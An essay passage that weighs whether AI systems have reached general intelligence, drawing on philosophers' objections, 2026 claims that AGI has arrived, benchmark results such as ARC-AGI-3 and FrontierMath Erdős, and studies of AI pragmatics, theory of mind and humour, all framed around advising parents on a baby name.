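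**Agency.** They accept that current models do not form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in response to new situations. An adviser does this in a small way when she decides to find out why the mother went quiet. But a chatbot can also ask why she went quiet once the parents have started the conversation, and they would have to approach a human adviser first too.

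Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed an inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but call it a human-centred bias to require the tasks that involve a body. They could avoid the problem by limiting their claim about AGI to tasks that people can do through conversation, which would still include interpreting a name and advising the parents.

### Feser on simulation

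The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, replies that Chen and colleagues never seriously define intelligence. Their definition uses the word "cognitive", but a cognitive task is often just a task that requires intelligence, which would make the definition circular. He also thinks it is too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence would satisfy it. A miner cannot prove he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, since pyrite is yellow too. Feser says that mathematics, language and science are results of intelligence, not intelligence itself. He thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one to another.

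Chen and colleagues could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks they mean, as they have begun to do. Their definition leaves out what intelligence consists of, but people could reliably identify gold long before they knew its atomic structure. The simulation problem is more serious, because their argument gives no reason to think that everything that performs like an intelligent being is intelligent.

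Feser believes we already know that AI only simulates intelligence, because programs respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. The letters of the word "love" usually express the concept of love, so a program that tracks the letters can imitate a human writer, but it will make mistakes when the letters don't carry their usual meaning. He compares this to a Penn and Teller trick, which we know is not real magic, however impressive it is, because they use sleight of hand.

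How much it matters that a machine is only simulating something depends on what it simulates. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, and a simulated promise similarly binds nobody. But a program that simulates addition produces correct sums, which people can use like any others. An interpretation of the name Ruth is like a sum, because the mother can recognise that it is true whatever produced it.

Feser accepts that more data may remove a program's mistakes, but says this would only make the simulation more convincing. He therefore gives no reason to expect the parents to get bad advice. He also has to explain why his argument does not apply to the brain, whose cells respond to chemical and electrical signals and not to meanings. He does not explain this in his reply, and refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for a fuller treatment.

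The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, makes a similar objection that depends more on evidence. We infer that other people are intelligent because intelligence best explains their behaviour, and that inference should consider how the behaviour came about. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an apple was grown, but a glance would not be enough if they knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. Engineers built language models to produce text like ours, so a wise remark from a model is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same remark from a person.

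Maudlin is right about this, but researchers can still accumulate weaker evidence by studying the inside of a model or giving it cases unlike any in its training data. Maudlin thinks output alone could never be sufficient, because a look-up table like Ned Block's imaginary machine could produce the same output.

### Smith-Ruiu on tasks

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu doubts that human life can be described as a list of tasks. He argued this in 2025, before Chen and colleagues published their article, in the essays in The Hinternet that first called AGI impossible and then proposed a better definition. If he is right, the written record also omits much of what a system would need to learn.

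Smith-Ruiu suggests in The Hinternet that most language is a way of sharing feeling and maintaining bonds, and that contracts and meeting minutes are late and specialised uses of it. In one of his examples, five-year-old twins start calling cows "bows" to see their mother's face change. It would be odd to say that they are exchanging information or solving a problem. In another, a couple say "cleepy" for "sleepy" in bed, and translating this as "I'm sleepy, and I love you" would spoil it. In his second essay in The Hinternet, he adds that people do not really wish to perform intellectual tasks, but wish, for example, to make a name for themselves or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong.

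This describes the parents well. "Choose a name" is the task on the hospital form, but the father is also mourning his mother, and the mother wants a place for her own family. A system that treated their conversation as a search for the best name would misunderstand them. But an adviser only has to recognise the mourning, not share in it. People also write about such things constantly, as Smith-Ruiu does when he explains to strangers why the twins' joke is funny.

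He also concedes, despite his title, that AGI would be possible in a world of universal surveillance and brain implants, where a machine would learn the rules of each private game as soon as the players did and could play along. He thinks such a world would be terrible. But if more recordings would be enough, then machines lack access to private life rather than the capacity to learn from it.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

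OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September 2026. "For me personally, I do think we're there," Greg Brockman said of AGI, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified as AGI. In an interview with Stratechery, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the next one. He also said that human judgement and oversight must remain forever. Like Weizenbaum, he separates what a machine can do from what it should be allowed to do, but he is far more optimistic about what it can do.

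A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces the post, which also says that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia hardware and that 400,000 more processors would come online next. Huang had made the same announcement earlier in the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that between the two announcements he had called the term effectively meaningless. Given these earlier statements and his commercial interest, his post is very weak evidence.

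Neither man specified a definition or a test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) therefore compared Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed, while noting that none is generally accepted. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, although the organisation that runs it warns that even mastering the benchmark would not prove AGI. The AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. It concluded that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

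These scores show that Astra is capable in many fields, but they come from tests with checkable answers and provide little evidence about judgement that depends on values.

Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and considers continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning unsolved problems. A consultant needs all three to remember what the mother said last week and revise her opinion.

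Elon Musk went further than Brockman and Huang. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, though he did not say which model he meant, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports Yann LeCun's reply that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice. Musk's example is a mathematical proof and LeCun's is a physical skill, so settling their argument would not show whether machines can judge what matters to people.

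### Which definitions require value-laden judgement

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often mean different things by it. OpenAI has used at least two definitions: a system that can perform all economically valuable work at least as well as humans (Fortune, 2026), and systems generally smarter than humans (The Next Web). The investment firm Sequoia calls AGI "the ability to figure things out". Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, objects that a simple line fitted to data also "figures out" a value for a new case, without any intelligence.

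| Definition of AGI | Does it require value-laden judgement? |
|---|---|
| Can do almost all cognitive tasks that humans can (Chen and colleagues) | Partly. It includes practical reasoning, but "almost all" allows exceptions |
| Can do all economically valuable work (OpenAI, as reported by Fortune) | Yes, if people pay for the judgement |
| Generally smarter than humans (OpenAI, as reported by The Next Web) | Only if being smart includes judging well |
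| Can figure things out (Sequoia) | No. Someone else can supply the goal |
| Could in principle learn any intellectual task a human could do (Smith-Ruiu) | Yes, but only the ability to learn it |
| Outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes. These occupations include therapy |

Small differences in how AGI is defined can affect whether a system must make value-laden judgements to qualify. OpenAI's charter refers to "most" economically valuable work, and a system could do most of it without ever counselling anyone. If a definition requires a fraction f of all tasks, a system has to make value-laden judgements only if the tasks that need them make up more than 1 − f of the total. With f = 95%, a system could fail every such task and still qualify, provided they were no more than 5% of the total. Gary Marcus and the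 policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a test of ten tasks, which a system passes by completing any eight.

Applying such a threshold requires counting tasks, and there is no natural way to count them. Smith-Ruiu imagines a village whose speech might be a form of Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Uzbekistan. Understanding these villagers is as much a human ability as understanding Russian, but a test of AGI is far more likely to include Russian because it has dictionaries, schools and state support. Interpreting a name could likewise count as one task, as a separate task for every culture, or only as part of "language".

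Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that choosing a definition of AGI is itself a value judgement. The economic definition, for example, includes Sophie Kihm's advice, because her clients pay for it, but excludes the same advice from a grandmother. Somebody has to choose paid work as the standard, and they may have good reasons, such as wanting to predict how AI will affect employment. Evidence can show whether GPT-6 Astra satisfies an agreed definition, but testing Astra can't show whether people were right to exclude the grandmother's advice.

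## Whether AI systems can frame problems for themselves

Several experiments in 2026 bear on Roitblat's claim that AI systems only solve problems that people have set up. Researchers hid the goal of a game from the system, gave models problems that no mathematician had solved, and asked them research questions that their authors had worked on for months.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games that come without instructions. On each turn the system receives one or more grids of 64 × 64 coloured cells, its progress through the game's levels, and a list of available actions, such as moving, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), nobody tells the system what the objects represent, what its actions do to them or what completes a level. In one game, the system has to work out that small patterned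 tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists goal-setting among the abilities the benchmark tests and defines it as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. Roitblat says people have to do something close to this for a machine.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a human baseline drawn from tests of about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it leaves out those who gave up. A system gets credit only for levels it completes, and less credit if it needs more actions than the baseline, so trying every possible move until something works scores badly.

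When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passing it the grids and returning its moves. Astra's scores also varied with how much reasoning the testers allowed it to do before each move:

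| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The second harness, the Provider Adapter, gave Astra a better memory. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it grew long. On the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and the rest of its reasoning was lost between requests.

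TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had found in July that Sol also did much better with the two memory features. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

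The adapter arguably doesn't add to the human help that Roitblat describes, because OpenAI designed these features for conversations in general, and they contain no hints about the rules or goal of any game. The human players kept their memories between moves too. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, and it will report both scores from now on.

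With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", recorded a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Nobody had given Astra a representation of this game, whereas Roitblat holds that the representation of a problem comes from people. Astra may have learned from earlier training what such games usually require, but people who have played video games have that advantage too.

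The game's designers had set a goal for each level, and the game registered when Astra reached it, so Astra did not have to choose a goal of its own. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have closed-ended goals.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of five models on 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős on a website. Bloom chose the 68 from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

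Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra solved three more, for a total of five of the 68. Each of those three solutions cost more than $300, which suggests the budget explains part of the low score in the main run. However, Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at other problems on the list without success, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

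The first problem on Bloom's website, for example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts.

Having to use Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The proof took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. A model that fails may therefore have found the right idea but run out of money while formalising it.

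These results count against Roitblat's prediction that models could not solve insight problems with no known answer. None of the five problems had a known solution in August 2026, so Astra cannot have been repeating one.

Roitblat could reply that the five were not insight problems. A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, and a machine might find one by searching for longer than a person would. Epoch AI says that mathematicians still need to study the solutions, so this reply remains plausible for now. It is less convincing for the unit distance conjecture, because recognising that a deep theorem bears on an old question about points in a plane is at least close to insight. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats that result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics autonomously. Roitblat's prediction was probably wrong, although such successes are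 still uncommon.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude would be a much bigger achievement, but the announcement alone does not establish which of them found the approach.

People also chose every question. Erdős thought the problems worth posing, and Bloom, as quoted by Epoch AI, wanted the most "difficult and interesting" of those that remained. He included a problem only if a person's solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem is worth caring about, and mathematicians disagree about the latter. Bloom said of an earlier list that every mathematician would wonder why some of the problems were on it, and Epoch AI expects the same of this one.

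### Open-ended research

Erdős stated his problems precisely, but much scientific research starts from a looser question, and the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, models that can use tools and work through many steps by themselves, could make that decision.

One test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for experiments, and access to the web, but not to the original paper. The researchers who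 wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents' engineering was much better than their science. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed people only for logistical matters such as passwords and a bug in their software. When Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

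The authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when those hypotheses failed small tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work.

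This changed the problem, but not in a helpful way. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The parents would be making the same leap if they spent two bad evenings on names and concluded that no name could ever please both families.

Each agent could send its drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not reconsider the approach, so they failed to replace a representation that was not working. The AI reviewer partly noticed the problem, but because both papers were bad, its rejections don't show whether it can recognise good research or simply rejects everything.

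Several things limit how much two papers can show. The graders knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. They also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or something else. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so how well a person would have done is unclear.

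The problem persisted with a different model and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the second question, found more realistic data but again ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Astra, which OpenAI released later, and could not properly test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

### Who directs research at AI companies

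AI companies can use stronger models than outsiders can, and they run them on a much larger scale. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". According to *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026), this means its agents can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of agent work for every human working day, which measures how long the agents ran rather than how much they achieved.

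OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This division of work is weak evidence that models would choose badly, because a company might keep such decisions for people even if its models chose well. Weizenbaum would have approved of keeping them for people, for reasons unrelated to the models' ability.

Anthropic published an index the same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which might count too much work as led by Claude. Even if the ratings are right, Claude could have led projects that someone else chose.

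The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with significant uncertainty.

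Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting researchers and less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models.

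Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Some of the public evidence is also hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the figure comes from interviews and informal polls.

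Most of these measurements concern work that Roitblat already accepts that machines can do. METR's doubling refers to well-specified tasks. The task was equally clear in METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR chose both the task, which was to make a training program run faster, and the measure of success. Participants working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6.

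### Research taste

Scientists use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which questions are worth asking and which approaches are worth continuing. Direct tests of it in AI systems are rare. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one a human researcher chose. According to gentic.news's summary of the results, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025, about what one would expect from two equally good researchers. By April 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached 64%.

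This is evidence of some taste, but of a limited kind. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing a project, because the project has already narrowed the options and supplied a purpose. Someone also has to judge which of two steps is better, and a step that looks wise at the time may lead nowhere. According to the same summary, the remaining human advantage is research taste, particularly in choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at recognising dead ends. The experiment did not test whether they could choose which problems matter, because the researchers supplied the questions.

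In a better test, models and researchers would each propose questions, and other scientists would pursue a random selection without knowing which ones came from models. The results would take years, and judges would still have to agree on which discoveries were worthwhile.

### Solving, reformulating and choosing

According to Roitblat, a general intelligence must be able to take a problem from its inception to a verified solution. This requires three abilities, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

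| Evidence | Solving the problem | Reformulating it | Choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra completed nearly everything with the Provider Adapter | Astra inferred the hidden goals and devised its own notation | The designers fixed the goals |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Astra solved 5 of 68 at least once | Unclear until mathematicians have studied the solutions | Erdős and Bloom |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The agents did the engineering but did not answer the questions | The agents made small changes and did not start again | The original authors |
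| AI companies | Models speed up well-specified work | Models often propose a better next step than a researcher | People, at least at OpenAI |

There is now little doubt that AI systems can solve problems when a computer can check the answer. People appear in every row of the last column, which seems to support Roitblat, but none of these tests asked a model to choose a problem, so they cannot show that models would choose badly. Many capable people also spend their careers on problems that an employer or supervisor picked for them.

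Reformulating matters most for the parents' adviser, because the parents already bring a problem. The adviser may need to see that "Ruth or Isla?" is the wrong question and that the mother wants her own family to have a place in the child's life. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra could test an interpretation by seeing whether the level ended. An adviser who misreads this family may get only a polite silence, which doesn't clearly reveal the mistake. When the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had no clear signal of success, they either kept to their first reading of the problem or gave it up too soon.

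## Whether AI systems can read what people mean and value

Someone who advises the parents will often have to infer what they leave unsaid. Suppose the father asks his wife what she thinks of the name Ruth, and she answers, "Well, it was your mother's name." Many listeners would take this as a refusal, though she hasn't explicitly said no. Researchers have tested AI systems on indirect remarks like this one, and on related skills such as keeping track of what other people know and understanding jokes.

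### Implied meaning

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (2026) includes a test item in which you ask Betsy how your friend Alex did in a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." You then choose what she meant from four sentences. The correct answer is that the performance was dull. The wrong ones are that Alex sang a song, that Betsy likes talent shows and that she is in love with Alex. If Betsy instead replies that Danny's performance was excellent, the correct answer is that she does not want to talk about Alex's. That reply is close to a polite refusal, since Betsy avoids being unkind without lying.

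*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared several models with people on indirect requests and remarks that convey a feeling, and found that larger models came closer to the human interpretations. The results for irony depend on the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did better than people on irony and other non-literal remarks. But in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), the later model GPT-4o did worse than people on irony with ordinary prompts. It matched them when the prompt referred to the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, so they look for a hidden meaning when a remark seems unhelpful. Because such a prompt contains nothing about the particular speaker, GPT-4o must already have been able to interpret the remarks, but did not always do so.

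Newer models reason in writing before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several of them on stories about lies, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and all got full marks. Sarcasm was slightly harder. In one story, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a packet of flour falls out of a cabinet and explodes everywhere. His father comes in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had not yet seen the mess. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models went wrong because they cannot picture the kitchen. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and even Claude with its reasoning switched off got full marks on sarcasm.

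All these tests count the usual interpretation as the right one. This is reasonable for Betsy, who exists only in the test. But the mother's remark about Ruth might be a refusal, or it might be a concession that the name's history is a strong reason to choose it. A system that always chose the more common interpretation would score well on these tests but still misunderstand some of the people it advised.

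### Keeping track of what others know

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes or wants. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it when she returns. De Haan and colleagues recount that in 2023 most language models did worse on some theory-of-mind tests than children aged seven to ten. The same year, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 could pass standard versions of these tests but fail after small changes, such as making a container transparent.

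In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, all but one of the models got full marks on the Sally-Anne stories. These stories are so well known that the models sometimes described them in their reasoning as a classic false-belief test. To check whether the models were relying on familiarity, the researchers wrote new stories using Ullman's changes. Each answer could score from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average over two questions per story.

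| Change to the story | Claude, with reasoning | Claude, without reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label on a box is wrong, but the box is see-through | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Jake cannot read the road sign he sees | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A friend has told Jake to ignore the label | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Jake filled the box and wrote the wrong label himself | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Lin moves Adu's flower between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
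| Lin moves the flower from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lin tells Adu by phone that he is moving the flower | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Reasoning made Claude much less sensitive to changes in wording. The two stories that almost every model failed are harder to interpret. De Haan and colleagues' correct answer is that Adu will see the flower on the suitcase as soon as he enters the room. Claude answered that he would look on the chest, where he had left it. According to the story, Adu does not know what happened while he was away, and there is no mention of him looking around. Many people might give Claude's answer, but de Haan and colleagues did not test any people. But Claude's reasoning treated the story as another Sally-Anne test, which suggests that it missed the point of the change.

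*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test whether models can act on what they infer about another player. Two players each have a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "soil", "herb" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "herb", which relates to both jobs. If only the chef knows the other's profession, both should choose "soil", because the gardener can't know that "oven" or "herb" relates to the chef's job. If neither knows, the best choice is "time", the only word unrelated to either job.

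Two players choosing at random would both pick the right word in 1 in 16 games, or about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in nearly 100% of games when one or both players knew. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only 20–30% when only one player knew. When neither knew, most models nearly always failed unless prompted to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without this prompt. A typical mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared.

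Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only leading model in the experiment, so the other models' poor results are weak evidence about the best current systems. The set-up may also have helped Gemini succeed, because Rocca and colleagues used Gemini to write the scenarios, and each model apparently played with a copy of itself, which would share its associations more closely than a person would.

The mistake would matter in the parents' case. If the mother told an adviser in private about her mother-in-law's remark at the wedding, and the adviser assumed that the father also knew, a careless question could start the quarrel she had avoided for years.

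### Explaining a joke and choosing the funnier one

Researchers can use jokes to test an AI system's understanding and taste separately. In the New Yorker's caption contest, readers submit captions for a cartoon and rate one another's entries. A system can correctly identify why a caption is supposed to be funny without being able to tell which of two captions readers preferred.

In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain about 300 captioned cartoons from written descriptions, and listed 499 points in total that good explanations must contain. In one cartoon, a politician at a podium tells woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." An explanation has to mention that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and that the word here also refers to the animal. OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the points, and several other leading models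 covered about 80%. On a harder subset, no model exceeded 60%.

A language model graded the explanations, and its errors probably made the main scores of the best models slightly too low. Narad and colleagues regard the scores as an upper bound, because the grader accepted 14.8% of the answers that human experts rejected and rejected 6.5% of those they accepted. But a strong model gives many more good answers than bad ones, so the grader wrongly rejects more of its answers than it wrongly accepts. If 85 answers out of 100 are good, it wrongly rejects about 5.5 and wrongly accepts about 2.2.

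*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and five experts in the New Yorker caption contest chose between two captions. The experts included Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest. In the easy pairs, one caption was among readers' ten favourites and the other ranked around 1,000th, while in the hard pairs one ranked in the thirties and the other just after 300th.

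| Who chose | Easy pairs correct | Hard pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, with prompts | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| o1, with prompts | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, after training on readers' preferences | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The comparison is not exact, because the experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind and saw the cartoons themselves, while the models read descriptions. An expert judged that over 85% of the explanations by o1-preview, an early version of o1, captured the humour, but o1 chose the readers' favourite only 69% of the time.

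Zhou and colleagues first tried to close the gap by assigning models a role. Telling GPT-4o to judge as Mankoff left its accuracy unchanged at 73.5%, though Mankoff himself was the best of the experts. Training GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions, together with the readers' preferences, worked much better. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) also had to use special training to reach 76.1% in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, which was above people without expertise and all the commercial models they tested. So models can learn a group's taste from a record of its choices, even when a description of the group is not enough.

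An individual's taste is harder to predict. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records of an online party game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, picked the same card as the player 13–18% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. Choosing the most popular card would have matched the player's choice 19% of the time. The models agreed with one another more often, 21–45% of the time, partly because they shared habits such as choosing jokes about the body.

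These figures partly reflect how much people differ. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people comparing pairs of jokes agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs, and Fettach and colleagues could not measure how often two players would have picked the same card. They also asked the models which card was funniest, whereas an adviser would need to know which card a particular player would find funniest. *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (2026) describes an experiment that separates these two questions by using only rounds in which a model would fail if it followed its own preference. The judge was another language model, however, so a similar test with human judges would be more informative.

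Models may also judge jokes by different qualities than people do. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) examined a Japanese form of improvised comedy and found that funniness was most closely associated with empathy in people's ratings and with novelty in the models'. The models also overrated answers unrelated to the question. A model with the same tendency, if asked to help a family choose a name, might recommend a clever one that means nothing to them.

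### What names suggest to a model

Models can infer a lot about people's origins from their names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared models' guesses with the self-reported race of voters in Florida and North Carolina. The models were right up to 84.7% of the time, against 68.2% for the standard statistical method, which combines surnames with the make-up of the local population. Adding details such as party registration raised the models' accuracy to 86.7%. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) extends the approach to religious sects in Lebanon and to castes elsewhere. The models remained accurate on artificial names that appear in no voter file, so they were not just remembering individual voters.

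Age is harder to infer from a name than gender. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT models using only the user names and display names of 263 people on X. The models identified gender correctly about 94% of the time but age group only 35% of the time, and their age estimates were off by about ten years on average. People often invent their user names, so these results are a poor guide to what a model would infer from a given name like Ruth.

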